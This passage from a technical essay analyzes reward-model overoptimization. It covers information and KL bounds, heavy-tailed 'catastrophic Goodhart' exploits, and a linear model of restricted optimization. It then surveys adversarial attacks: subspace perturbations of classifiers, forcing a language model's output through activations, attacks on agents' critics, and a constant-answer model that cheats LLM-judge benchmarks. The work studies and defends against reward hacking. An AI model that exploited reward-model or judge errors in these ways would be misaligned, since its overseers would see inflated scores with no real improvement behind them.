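If the options are m equally good estimates with independent, identically distributed errors, picking the highest has a mutual information of ln m. The bound is then σ√(2 ln m), the familiar result for the optimizer's curse. Picking at random from the top 100 of 1,000 has a mutual information of ln 10, which lowers the bound from 3.7σ to 2.1σ. A choice can also depend heavily on the data without causing bias. In Russo and Zou's example, a researcher picks the biological marker whose measurements vary most and then reports its average. In normally distributed data the sample average is independent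 of the sample variance, so the choice carries no information about the error in the average.

For a reward model, the options are the possible answers to a prompt and the estimates are their proxy rewards. The policy's average KL divergence from its starting point equals this mutual information plus the divergence between the average optimized policy and the starting one. Suppose every reward model trained on the same population of raters would make the policy more polite by the same amount. That change increases the KL divergence but carries no information about the random errors of any particular reward model, so it does not add to the selection bias those errors cause. KL can therefore overstate the risk from random errors. The tighter bound, however, assumes that each estimate is right on average, so it misses the biases that survive retraining.

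### How much M comparisons can buy

A KL budget takes no account of how much the reward model has learned. Aouad and colleagues bring in the number of comparisons in its training data, M. In their model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers suitable. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, and the optimizer sees the results. The starting policy is reward-blind, meaning that its choices are independent of the rewards. For any policy within B nats of it,

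gold gain ≤ σ√(2 min{B, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with B comes from the entropy inequality, as before. For the other part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The optimizer has no information about the rest, so their expected reward is μ. At most about 2pM of the compared answers suit any given prompt, and even an optimizer with their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best one. The best of that many normal variables exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) on average. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an answer with expected reward μ instead.

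Adding preference data raises this ceiling slowly because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If 1% of answers suit each prompt, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2σ, and increasing the budget beyond 8.7 nats does not raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to 4.7σ.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to approach the bound. The annotators take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. With 300,000 comparisons, this covers 774 answers and ranks them completely if the labels are accurate. The optimizer then draws about e^B of the ranked answers that suit the prompt, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked one. This stays within the budget and gains roughly σ√(2 min{B, ln(p√(2M))}) when both terms are large. Replacing M with its square root halves the logarithm, so for a fixed p and plenty of data, this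 gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound. If the labels are noisy, the optimizer can rank answers by the share of comparisons they won, and the loss from misranking disappears as the number of compared answers grows.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. They used its labels to train proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded each proxy's highest gold gain. With accurate labels, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, depending on the size of the proxy. When noise reversed a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies. For the smallest proxy with accurate labels, a line in √M explained only 80% and a line in M 57%. The results were almost the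 same when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a smooth reweighting of the sampled answers towards higher scores.

This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence that they follow a square root. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted almost as well as the square root with accurate labels (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noisy ones. The variety of prompts also rose with the number of comparisons, because each prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000.

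The theory explains why gold reward stops rising but not why it falls. In the construction, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. Every policy's proxy reward therefore equals its gold reward on average, so there is no exploitation. A trained reward model has no such guarantee and can fall short of this ceiling by any amount.

### Where the number of parameters could enter

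These bounds depend on the spread of the rewards or errors, the distance moved, the information used and the amount of preference data, but not on the control dimension, k. For example, a policy 2 nats from its starting point can gain at most 2σ, however many parameters the optimizer tuned.

Having few parameters could still help by limiting the KL an optimizer can reach. Suppose answers have k independent features, each with a standard normal distribution under the starting policy, and each parameter can shift the mean of one feature by at most c. Shifting all k means by c gives a KL of kc²/2 nats, so the gain is at most σc√k. If c is 0.1, the gain is at most 0.1σ with one parameter and σ with 100.

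But this works only because c limits the range of each parameter. Without that limit, one parameter can reach any KL. Best-of-n has a single parameter, n, but increasing it from 4 to 60,000 raises the ceiling on its gain from 1.1σ to 4.5σ.

Tuning one parameter can also be enough to get nearly the highest proxy reward possible for a given KL budget. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's proxy reward, and rescales, so its only parameter is τ. Sampling from it directly is impractical, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a close substitute called Best-of-Poisson. It picks a number from a Poisson distribution with an adjustable mean, generates that many answers, and keeps the one with the highest score. When scores are uniformly distributed, it matches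 the optimal policy's proxy reward with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence.

Training a whole network can gain much less proxy reward per nat of KL than best-of-n, which has only one number to tune. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO, GRPO and DPO on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical maximum at every KL they tested, while all three training algorithms fell well below it.

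Limiting the number of parameters can also limit information, because a trained control with b bits can carry at most b ln 2 nats of information about the reward model's errors, however far it moves the policy. For an adapter with thirteen 16-bit parameters, that is 144 nats in total. If the adapter moved the policy by 10 nats on each of 7,500 prompts, the KL divergence would add up to 75,000 nats. Such an adapter is therefore far safer than its KL suggests when the errors are random and vary from prompt to prompt. The information limit gives no protection against a bias that all prompts share, so the operator has to rely on the KL budget there.

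Russo and Zou prove a related bound for classifiers that depends explicitly on dimension. If a family of classifiers has VC dimension d, training on n labels uses at most about d ln(en/d) nats of information from them, and the training error understates the true error by at most about √(d ln(en/d)/(2n)). For linear classifiers without an intercept, d equals the number of parameters. With 7,500 labels, the limit is 8 percentage points for 13 parameters and 45 points for 1,000. Like the bits-of-control bound, this one limits overfitting to random errors in the labels.

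### When a tiny divergence buys an enormous score

All the bounds based on σ and KL assume that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Slightly heavier tails weaken these bounds gradually. For a family of distributions with tails between normal and exponential, Mroueh's bound becomes σ√(2B) + cB, where c depends on the tail. If the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, no bound based on KL holds.

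Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can gain any amount of it at any KL above zero. The policy in their proof raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. The average score rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of the answers now score at least t. The KL is about (c/t) · ln(1/q) nats, where q is the starting probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

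Suppose the scoring error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. The table shows two policies that each raise the average error by 15 points.

| Threshold | Starting probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats |

This error has a standard deviation of 0.87, so the same gain would require 150 nats under the formula σₑ√(2B). The gold reward hardly changes, because at least 99% of the answers come from almost the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

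Bounds based on mutual information fail in the same way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe an analyst who usually reports an estimate chosen at random but occasionally reports the highest. As the number of estimates grows, the analyst reports the highest less often, at a rate that keeps the mutual information bounded. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the selection bias still grows without limit.

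They propose capping a different measure of distance, the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. The second policy in the table is only 0.0003 nats from the start in KL, but 18 nats away in Rényi divergence of order 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a cap of 1 nat on it would limit exploitation to 1.3σₑ for any error with a finite standard deviation. Best-of-n also avoids the worst of the problem, since it can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. That protection comes from the size of n, not from having only one parameter.

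The policies in the table have only two parameters, the threshold and the new probability of exceeding it. Limiting the number of parameters therefore doesn't rule them out if the control can check the score of every answer. A fixed steering vector or a small adapter probably can't produce these policies, because it would have to make a few particular answers millions of times more likely while leaving the others almost unchanged. That would be an advantage of small controls, but none of these theorems proves it.

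### Whether real errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that catastrophic policies exist if the tails are heavy enough, but not that training will find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found none. The larger model's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chat model were close to normally distributed, with the longer tail on the low side. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens also looked normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous.

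Because random samples rarely reach the extremes, they also searched for strings that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Exploiting such a string would be a very inefficient use of a KL budget, because a policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from its starting point and would gain only about 0.02 points.

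This evidence makes catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those two models under ordinary optimization but doesn't rule it out. A sample of 16,000 texts provides almost no information about errors rarer than one in 16,000, and the exploits in the table start at one in a billion or less. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, although heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too. Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models' scores often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, but they treat deliberate attacks on a model's weaknesses as a source of heavy tails.

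An operator can avoid relying on this evidence by clipping the scores. If proxy and gold rewards both lie between −1 and 1, the error lies between −2 and 2, so σₑ is at most 2 and the cap on exploitation holds. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping is a mistake where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. If a trading system's rewards were clipped, for example, every loss beyond the limit would receive the same penalty, however large it was.

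Light tails keep the cap on exploitation valid, but they don't guarantee that gold reward keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues prove that it does if the errors are also independent of quality and quality has no upper limit. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption. They found that when quality and error are jointly normal, gold reward still rises without limit as long as quality varies more than the error. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with quality, their formula gives a gold reward that falls as the proxy reward rises. For example, if quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers gold reward by a quarter of a point.

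El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They relate the difference to the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi's work suggests that the dependence between error and gold reward also matters. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur on bad answers, and strong optimization reduces gold reward to its minimum.

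Light-tailed errors can cause overoptimization even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is standard normal, and the reward model makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers whose quality lies between −1 and 0, and no errors on the rest. Raising the score an answer needs to pass at first selects for quality. Eventually almost every answer that passes is a mediocre one with a large error, and average quality falls back to zero. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to have light tails, so they suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall.

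## A linear model: what restricting the directions does to true and false gains

The bounds so far limit how many policies an optimizer can choose from, or how far it can move, but not the directions in which it can move. This section limits the directions in a toy model simple enough to solve by hand. If the directions are random, real improvement and exploitation shrink by the same factor on average. To reduce exploitation more than real improvement, someone has to pick directions that favour real improvement.

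### The model

This section uses the previous section's example, in which answers have independent standard normal features and each parameter shifts the average of one of them. With d features, the optimizer controls a vector θ of d numbers. The gold reward is a sum of the features with weights t, so a shift of θ changes it by t·θ. The reward model uses the weights t + e instead, so the same shift changes the proxy reward by (t + e)·θ. Exploitation is the difference between these two changes, e·θ. The vector t is the gradient of the gold reward, the direction in which it rises fastest, and e is the gradient of the reward model's error.

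Let t and e be at right angles, so that errors are unrelated to quality, and let θ have a length of at most 1. The KL divergence in this model is |θ|²/2, so it is at most half a nat.

Suppose d = 10,000, |t| = 1 and |e| = 3, which makes for a poor reward model. The optimizer gains the most proxy reward by pointing θ in the direction of t + e. The proxy gain is then |t + e| = √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, and the gold gain is t·(t + e)/|t + e| = 1/3.16 = 0.32. The ratio of gold gain to proxy gain, which we call the exchange rate, is therefore a tenth. Gao and colleagues derive the same ratio for a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise. In their derivation, the ratio is the gold reward's share of the total variance, here 1/(1 + 9).

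### What a random subspace keeps

If the optimizer can use only k directions, θ must lie in a k-dimensional subspace. For any such θ, v·θ depends only on Pv, the projection of v onto the subspace. The best θ points along P(t + e), and its proxy gain is the length of that projection.

If the subspace is random, it keeps on average a share k/d of any vector's squared length. To prove this, choose k perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q_k that span the subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem,

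|Pv|² = (q₁·v)² + … + (q_k·v)².

Each q is equally likely to point in any direction, so the average of (q·v)² is the same for every unit vector v. Over d perpendicular unit vectors, these squares sum to |q|² = 1, so each averages 1/d. Adding k terms gives k/d, which is multiplied by |v|² for a vector v of any other length. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) makes essentially the same argument.

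In high dimensions, most random subspaces keep close to the average share of a vector's squared length. With 100 directions out of 10,000, that share is about 1%, so the vector keeps about 10% of its length. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) analyzes attacks on classifiers using a bound that implies fewer than one such subspace in 100,000 would keep less than 5% of the length.

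The optimizer's proxy gain therefore falls from 3.16 to about 0.32. The gold gain is t·P(t + e)/|P(t + e)|. Its numerator averages |t|² · k/d = 0.01, because the cross term t·Pe averages zero when t and e are at right angles. Dividing by 0.32 gives a gold gain of 0.03. With a hundredth of the directions, the optimizer makes a tenth of both gains, so the ratio of gold gain to proxy gain is unchanged. This is because a random subspace is chosen independently of quality and error, so the projection shrinks t and e by the same factor on average.

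This exchange rate is an average over subspaces, and with very few directions the result varies widely from one subspace to another. Given one random direction, the optimizer moves along it whichever way raises the proxy reward. There is a 40% chance that this lowers the gold reward (the angle between t and t + e, 71.6°, divided by 180°). The chance falls to about one in eight with 13 random directions and to less than one in a thousand with 100.

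Guaranteeing that the true reward won't fall, even in the worst case, takes far more directions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies small decision problems in which reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. It proves that if the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors could be anything up to φ, a move is certain not to lower the true reward only if its proxy gain per unit of distance is at least sin φ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. For φ = 71.6°, sin φ is 0.95. In the linear model, a random subspace meets this condition only when √(k/d) is at least 0.95, which takes about 9,000 of the 10,000 directions. The full control meets it because it moves straight along the proxy's gradient. A restricted control moves mostly perpendicular to that gradient, and the perpendicular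 part of its step can point against t.

### Choosing the directions

The results change completely when the directions are not random. The table keeps the length of θ at 1.

| Directions available | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Exploitation | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 2.85 | 0.10 |
| 100 at random | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| t and 99 at random | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
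| Only e | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Only t + e | 3.16 | 0.32 | 2.85 | 0.10 |

In the third row, the subspace keeps all of t but only about 1% of e's squared length. The squared proxy gain is 1 + 0.09, so the proxy gain is 1.04 and the gold gain is 1/1.04 = 0.96. The restricted optimizer's real improvement is three times that of the unrestricted one, which moves mostly in the direction of the error.

In the fourth row, an optimizer with one parameter exploits the reward model slightly more than an optimizer with all 10,000. The larger optimizer can copy anything the smaller one does, but it maximizes proxy reward rather than the gap between proxy and gold reward, so it ends up with slightly less exploitation and some real improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) proves that a smaller class of policies can't have a larger worst-case gap than a class that contains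 it. The fourth row is consistent with this, because the worst-case gap in the full space is 3, when θ points along e, and the larger optimizer doesn't choose that direction.

The last row shows why counting parameters is misleading. In a linear model, the full optimizer moves along a single line, so one parameter that moves the model along that line reproduces the result of training all 10,000. An engineer who picks directions by how quickly they raise the proxy reward will tend to find this line, where the exchange rate is a tenth.

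In general, if a subspace keeps a share a of t's squared length and a share b of e's, and the cross term is negligible, the exchange rate is

a|t|² / (a|t|² + b|e|²).

Restricting the directions changes the exchange rate only through the ratio of a to b, which is 1 on average for a random subspace of any size. Here, a ratio of 9 would raise the exchange rate to one half, and reaching it doesn't require knowing t exactly. Suppose the engineer has one direction that has a correlation of 0.3 with t and is otherwise random, and adds 99 random directions. The subspace then keeps about 9.9% of t's squared length and 1% of e's. The proxy gain is 0.43 and the gold gain is 0.23, compared with a gold gain of 0.32 for the full optimizer, while exploitation falls from 2.85 to 0.21.

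Even a rough direction has to come from a source other than the reward model, such as a small set of reliably correct examples. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set to choose the directions for training.

Wahi gives a nonlinear example with five possible answers and an initial average gold reward of 0.31. One control has a single parameter with a limited range, which shifts probability along a fixed ordering of the answers. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor answers, strong optimization with this control ends at a gold reward of 0.60, compared with 0.40 for a control that can reweight all five answers freely. The restriction helps because the parameter can't concentrate all the probability on the worst of the overrated answers. When the proxy instead overrates the most common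 answer, which is worthless, the same parameter lowers gold reward to 0.04.

### Removing the limit on length

All the gains in the table are proportional to the length of θ. With one random direction, the proxy gain is typically about 3.16/√10,000 = 0.03 at length 1, about 3 at length 100 and about 300 at length 10,000. As θ gets longer, the proxy gain can grow without limit unless the direction is exactly at right angles to t + e, and exploitation usually can too. If the direction is e, all of the proxy gain is exploitation.

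An optimizer can fully offset a random restriction by taking a longer step. With 100 random directions, moving ten times as far gives a proxy gain of 3.16 and a gold gain of 0.32, the same as a step of length 1 with every direction available. In general, the optimizer needs to move √(d/k) times as far. The KL divergence rises with the square of the length, here from 0.5 to 50 nats, so a KL budget would prevent this. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) derives the same trade-off for attacks on a linear classifier, and its experiments on image classifiers follow it closely.

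The formula also covers other ways of measuring length. If the operator limits each parameter separately, for example to between −0.01 and 0.01, the largest possible gain is a sum with one term per parameter. Opening a random 1% of the parameters then leaves 1% of the gain instead of 10%, but real improvement and exploitation still shrink equally on average.

Weakening the limit on distance can have a much steeper effect in a language model than in the linear model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the influence of the proxy's errors grows exponentially as the KL penalty falls, because the optimal policy contains the factor e^(r/τ).

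### When moving has a cost

In the model so far, gold reward never falls when the optimizer has every direction, however far it goes. Gao and colleagues point out that independent noise of this kind can't explain the declines they measured. One way to produce a decline is to give movement itself a cost, so that the gold reward changes by

t·θ − c|θ|²/2.

The cost stands for damage that the reward model doesn't detect, such as lost knowledge or less fluent writing. Experiments with steering vectors support its quadratic shape. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) added vectors of increasing length to the internal activations of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model. The targeted behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, changed roughly linearly with the length at first. The probability of answering unrelated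 exam questions correctly fell roughly with the square of the length. They explain the quadratic fall by assuming that the vector is effectively random relative to the knowledge needed for those questions. The fall can be quadratic only for moderate lengths, since a probability can't go below zero.

If a control gains *a* points of gold reward per unit of length *L*, minus a penalty of *cL*²/2, gold reward peaks at *a*²/(2*c*) when *L* = *a*/*c*. The table uses *c* = 1.

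| Directions available | Length at gold peak | Height of peak | Gold change at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| 100 at random | 0.03 | 0.0005 | −0.47 |
| t and 99 at random | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Only e | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The random restriction now does harm. Gold reward peaks at a tenth of the distance and a hundredth of the height. A restricted optimizer that moves the full allowed distance ends with less gold reward than an unrestricted one, because it loses just as much from moving but makes only a tenth of the progress. It also does worse when the two are compared at the same proxy gain, because it has to move ten times as far to get there and so loses a hundred times as much from moving.

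The restriction looks better when training uses the penalty τ · KL instead of a fixed cap. The optimizer then stops at θ = P(t + e)/τ, so a control with a weaker hold on the proxy reward also moves less. The average gold change is

(k/d) · (1/τ − 5/τ²).

With τ = 2, the full control loses 0.75 points of gold reward, while 100 random directions lose only 0.0075. With τ = 10, the full control gains 0.05 points and the random directions gain 0.0005. The restriction therefore shrinks both the loss from a badly tuned penalty and the gain from a well-tuned one by a factor of 100. An operator who could raise τ from 2 to 10 would do better to keep all the directions.

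The true reward can decline even without a cost. In the decision problems that Karwowski and colleagues study, both rewards are linear and the decline comes from the limits on possible behaviour. An optimizer increases the proxy reward until it reaches one of these limits, then moves along the limit, which may reduce the true reward. They found such declines in 19.3% of 30,400 simulated cases.

With either kind of decline, limiting the number of directions doesn't cap exploitation unless the update's length is also limited. It improves the ratio of true to false gain only if the chosen directions keep a larger share of t than of e.

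### What the model leaves out

The assumption that t and e are at right angles is often wrong. If e points partly against t, the reward model undervalues real improvement. If the part of e that opposes t is larger than t, gold reward falls from the first step, both when every direction is available and, on average, in a random subspace. Some errors are harmless or even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that wrongly giving mediocre answers a low score can speed up training, because mediocre answers otherwise gain probability and delay progress towards the best ones.

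The linear model also assumes that the reward model's gradient is the same everywhere. The gradient of a real reward model varies, and Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. When they trained a small model on school arithmetic with another language model as the judge, the gradient grew steeper just as true accuracy collapsed. Penalizing steep gradients prevented the collapse. On a sharp peak, e is much larger than it was at the start, so the linear model would underestimate exploitation.

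Curvature can also weaken a restricted control. Dohmatob and colleagues show that when a function's gradient can change only at a limited rate, the change an attacker is guaranteed to achieve depends on the square of the projected gradient. For a random subspace, that guaranteed change shrinks by a factor of k/d, instead of √(k/d) as in the linear model. A random set of 100 directions might therefore miss a sharp peak that a single direction aimed at it would reach.

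The largest omission is probably the frozen network between the parameters and the answers. In the linear model, each number in θ shifts one feature by the same amount in every answer. A steering vector is also constant, but later layers combine it with the prompt, so Wolf and colleagues let its effect on the final layer depend on the question. Changing one parameter can therefore improve the answers to some prompts while exploiting the reward model on others, with a different t and e for each prompt. The linear model describes only the average of these effects, and only while the changes are small enough for the network to respond in proportion.

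## Attack experiments: fooling classifiers and judges with few degrees of freedom

According to the linear model, an optimizer with k random directions out of d can match an unrestricted one by moving √(d/k) times as far. Real networks are not linear, so this prediction needs testing. The best tests come from research on adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can change only k of an image's d dimensions is much like an optimizer with k tunable parameters. The experiments confirm the prediction for random directions. But when the attacker chooses the directions, one can be enough, and language models acting as judges have accepted answers consisting of a single punctuation mark.

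### Random directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured how far an image has to move before its label changes. Let r be the length of the smallest change that works when every direction is available, and r_k the length when the change must lie in a random k-dimensional subspace. For a linear classifier, they proved that

r_k ≈ r√(d/k),

because the subspace keeps about k/d of the squared length of the classifier's gradient. The approximation is good once k is in the hundreds. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change ten times as large, which may still be too small to see. With a single random direction, on a photograph made of 150,000 numbers, the factor is nearly 400 and the change is obvious.

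The boundary between two labels in a real network is curved, so a long step in an oblique direction might miss it. Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. They proved that the square-root law still holds, up to a modest constant, if this radius is large enough. For an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions, the radius must be at least 500 times r.

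They then tested the law on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and a new random subspace for every image. The networks classified handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), small photographs (CIFAR-10) or larger photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet). With a quarter of the dimensions, the average change needed was within 1% of the prediction. With a hundredth, it was 4% to 10% larger than predicted. Individual results varied most for the digits, where a hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight.

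Attacks can also succeed in a subspace that isn't strictly random. In one demonstration, the attacker could add only shifted and resized copies of three printed words to an image, and these copies spanned about 0.4% of the dimensions. A combination of them too faint to see in the final image changed the label.

Godfrey and colleagues fixed the size of the change and measured how often the attack succeeded. They start from a linear classifier, which assigns a label according to the sign of w·x + b. If the columns of U span the subspace, the smallest change within it that reaches the boundary has size

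|w·x + b| / |Uᵀw|_q.

The numerator is the classifier's margin on the image, and the denominator is the part of w that the subspace keeps. The exponent q depends on how the attacker's budget measures size. For ordinary length, q is 2. If the budget ε limits the change to each pixel value separately, q is 1. For a random subspace, the denominator averages about (k/d)^(1/q) times its full value. The chance of success should therefore depend only on the product

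ε(k/d)^(1/q).

To test this, they trained one network on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For every image they drew a random subspace, spanned either by randomly chosen pixel values or by random perpendicular directions, and repeatedly moved the image along the gradient within that subspace. On ImageNet they did this for 10,000 images. The success rates for different values of k formed separate curves when plotted against ε, but the curves almost coincided when plotted against the product. They matched less closely when the budget limited the total change across all pixels.

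Success fell markedly only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the dimensions. That figure depends on how large a change the attacker is allowed, so it is not a safety threshold. By their formula, the attacker needs half as many dimensions if the limit on the change to each pixel doubles, and a quarter as many if the limit on the change's total length doubles. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack on ImageNet classifiers that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000, or 1.1%. Under the square-root law, an attack limited to that share of the dimensions requires a change about 9.5 times as long as one that can use them all.

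*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) varied d instead of k, using image sets designed to isolate the effect of resolution. It found that adversarial examples become steadily easier to make as resolution rises. On one set, the mean squared change per pixel needed to cause a wrong label fell about 15-fold between resolutions of 64 and 400. This made the attack harder to see, but the total squared change rose about 2.5-fold because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks themselves.

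### Controlling a language model's output

Image classifiers turn a large input into one of a few labels, but a language model's output can be as long as the attacker likes, so researchers can measure how much output an attacker can dictate with each unit of control. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured this in models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

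A language model first converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector of numbers. Fort took a random text, added a perturbation to the vectors of its first *a* tokens, and optimized the perturbation for 300 steps, with no limit on its size, to make the model continue with a particular string of random tokens. The longest string that the attack could force half the time grew in proportion to *a*. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, changing the 2,048 numbers that represent one token was enough to control about 128 tokens of output, or one for every 16 numbers.

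Fort also restricted the attack to a random fraction f of the numbers, down to an eighth, and required the same perturbation to work on n different texts at once, up to eight. Both changes weakened it in proportion:

longest controlled output = κ·f·*a*/n,

where κ is a constant for each model. In bits, the attacker had to control 15 to 25 bits of input for each bit of output in five models from one family, and 27 to 49 in three others. Replacing input tokens was a much weaker attack per token, but in the one model where Fort tried it, its strength per bit was within a factor of two.

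Here the effect grows with k itself, whereas in the image experiments it grew with √k for a budget of fixed length. This is probably because Fort limited the number of values the attacker could set but not the distance. The result therefore resembles the earlier bound based on bits of control and supports its main intuition that fewer numbers give less control over details.

However, exploiting a reward model is much easier than dictating an exact string. Steering an answer into the best-scoring thousandth of the possibilities takes about 10 bits. At 20 input bits per output bit, that requires 200 input bits, or about thirteen 16-bit numbers. This estimate is rough because Fort measured exact strings, not scores.

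The division by n matters more for a tuned policy, because the same steering vector is applied to every prompt. If the formula held far beyond the eight texts Fort tried, one vector of 2,048 numbers applied to 7,500 prompts could control about one token for every 59 prompts. Such a vector could not encode a separate exploit for each prompt, but it could still push the policy towards the same exploit on all of them.

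### Chosen directions

An attacker who can choose the subspace does much better than √(k/d). Dohmatob and colleagues show that a subspace's usefulness depends on how much of the classifier's gradient it keeps on each image. If the gradients for different images point in similar directions, the attacker can find those directions from a sample of images and perturb images only along them.

Let s be the share of the gradients' squared length that the chosen k directions keep on average. The share they lose then averages 1 − s. By Markov's inequality, which says that a positive quantity can't often be much larger than its average, the fraction of images on which the subspace keeps less than a proportion α of the gradient's length is at most

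(1 − s)/(1 − α²).

If s is 0.9, the subspace keeps at least half the gradient's length on at least 87% of images. A random subspace would need about a quarter of all the dimensions to keep half the length, while k in this formula could be 1.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the case of k = 1 on simulated data and on a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from eights. They computed gradients for 1,000 examples and found that one direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other. Adding a vector in that direction to new examples fooled the classifiers, and the success rate rose quickly as the vector got longer. A single change that works on many inputs is called a universal perturbation. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of the field that such perturbations suggest that the boundaries around different inputs share a small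 set of perpendicular directions.

In some geometries, the attacker doesn't even need to choose a direction. Suppose a classifier gives one label to points inside a ball and another to points outside it. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a small push in any direction moves most points out. Dohmatob and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, in 10,000 dimensions, moving every point by 5% of the radius in the same arbitrary direction changes at least 95% of the labels. Real data don't fill a ball evenly, so this shows only that one dimension can be enough for an attack.

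Restricting the directions of a perturbation can even help an attacker. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), which borrows the idea behind LoRA, finds that successful perturbations tend to have a low-rank structure. It studies black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query the classifier but can't see its gradient, and so must try random changes. Confining these trials to the low-rank subspace made the attacks more successful and more efficient. Reinforcement learning also works by trying things and scoring them. If a small set of tunable parameters can produce an exploit, training only those parameters might therefore find it sooner than full fine-tuning would, because there are fewer alternatives to try.

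The closest image experiment to reward model exploitation is *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that act on images. Such an agent can contain a critic, a network that estimates future reward. The attack first uses the critic's gradients to perturb recorded frames, with all 12,288 pixel dimensions free to change. It then stacks these perturbations into a matrix, extracts the few directions that account for most of them, and confines all later attacks to those directions. An engineer who chose an adapter's directions by how strongly they raise the proxy reward would follow almost the same procedure.

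### Constant answers and single tokens

Many developers now use a language model as the reward model, asking it to compare two answers or judge whether an answer is correct. Developers also use such judges to rank models on public benchmarks. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" to three of these benchmarks. The null model has no trainable parameters and returns the same text for every question.

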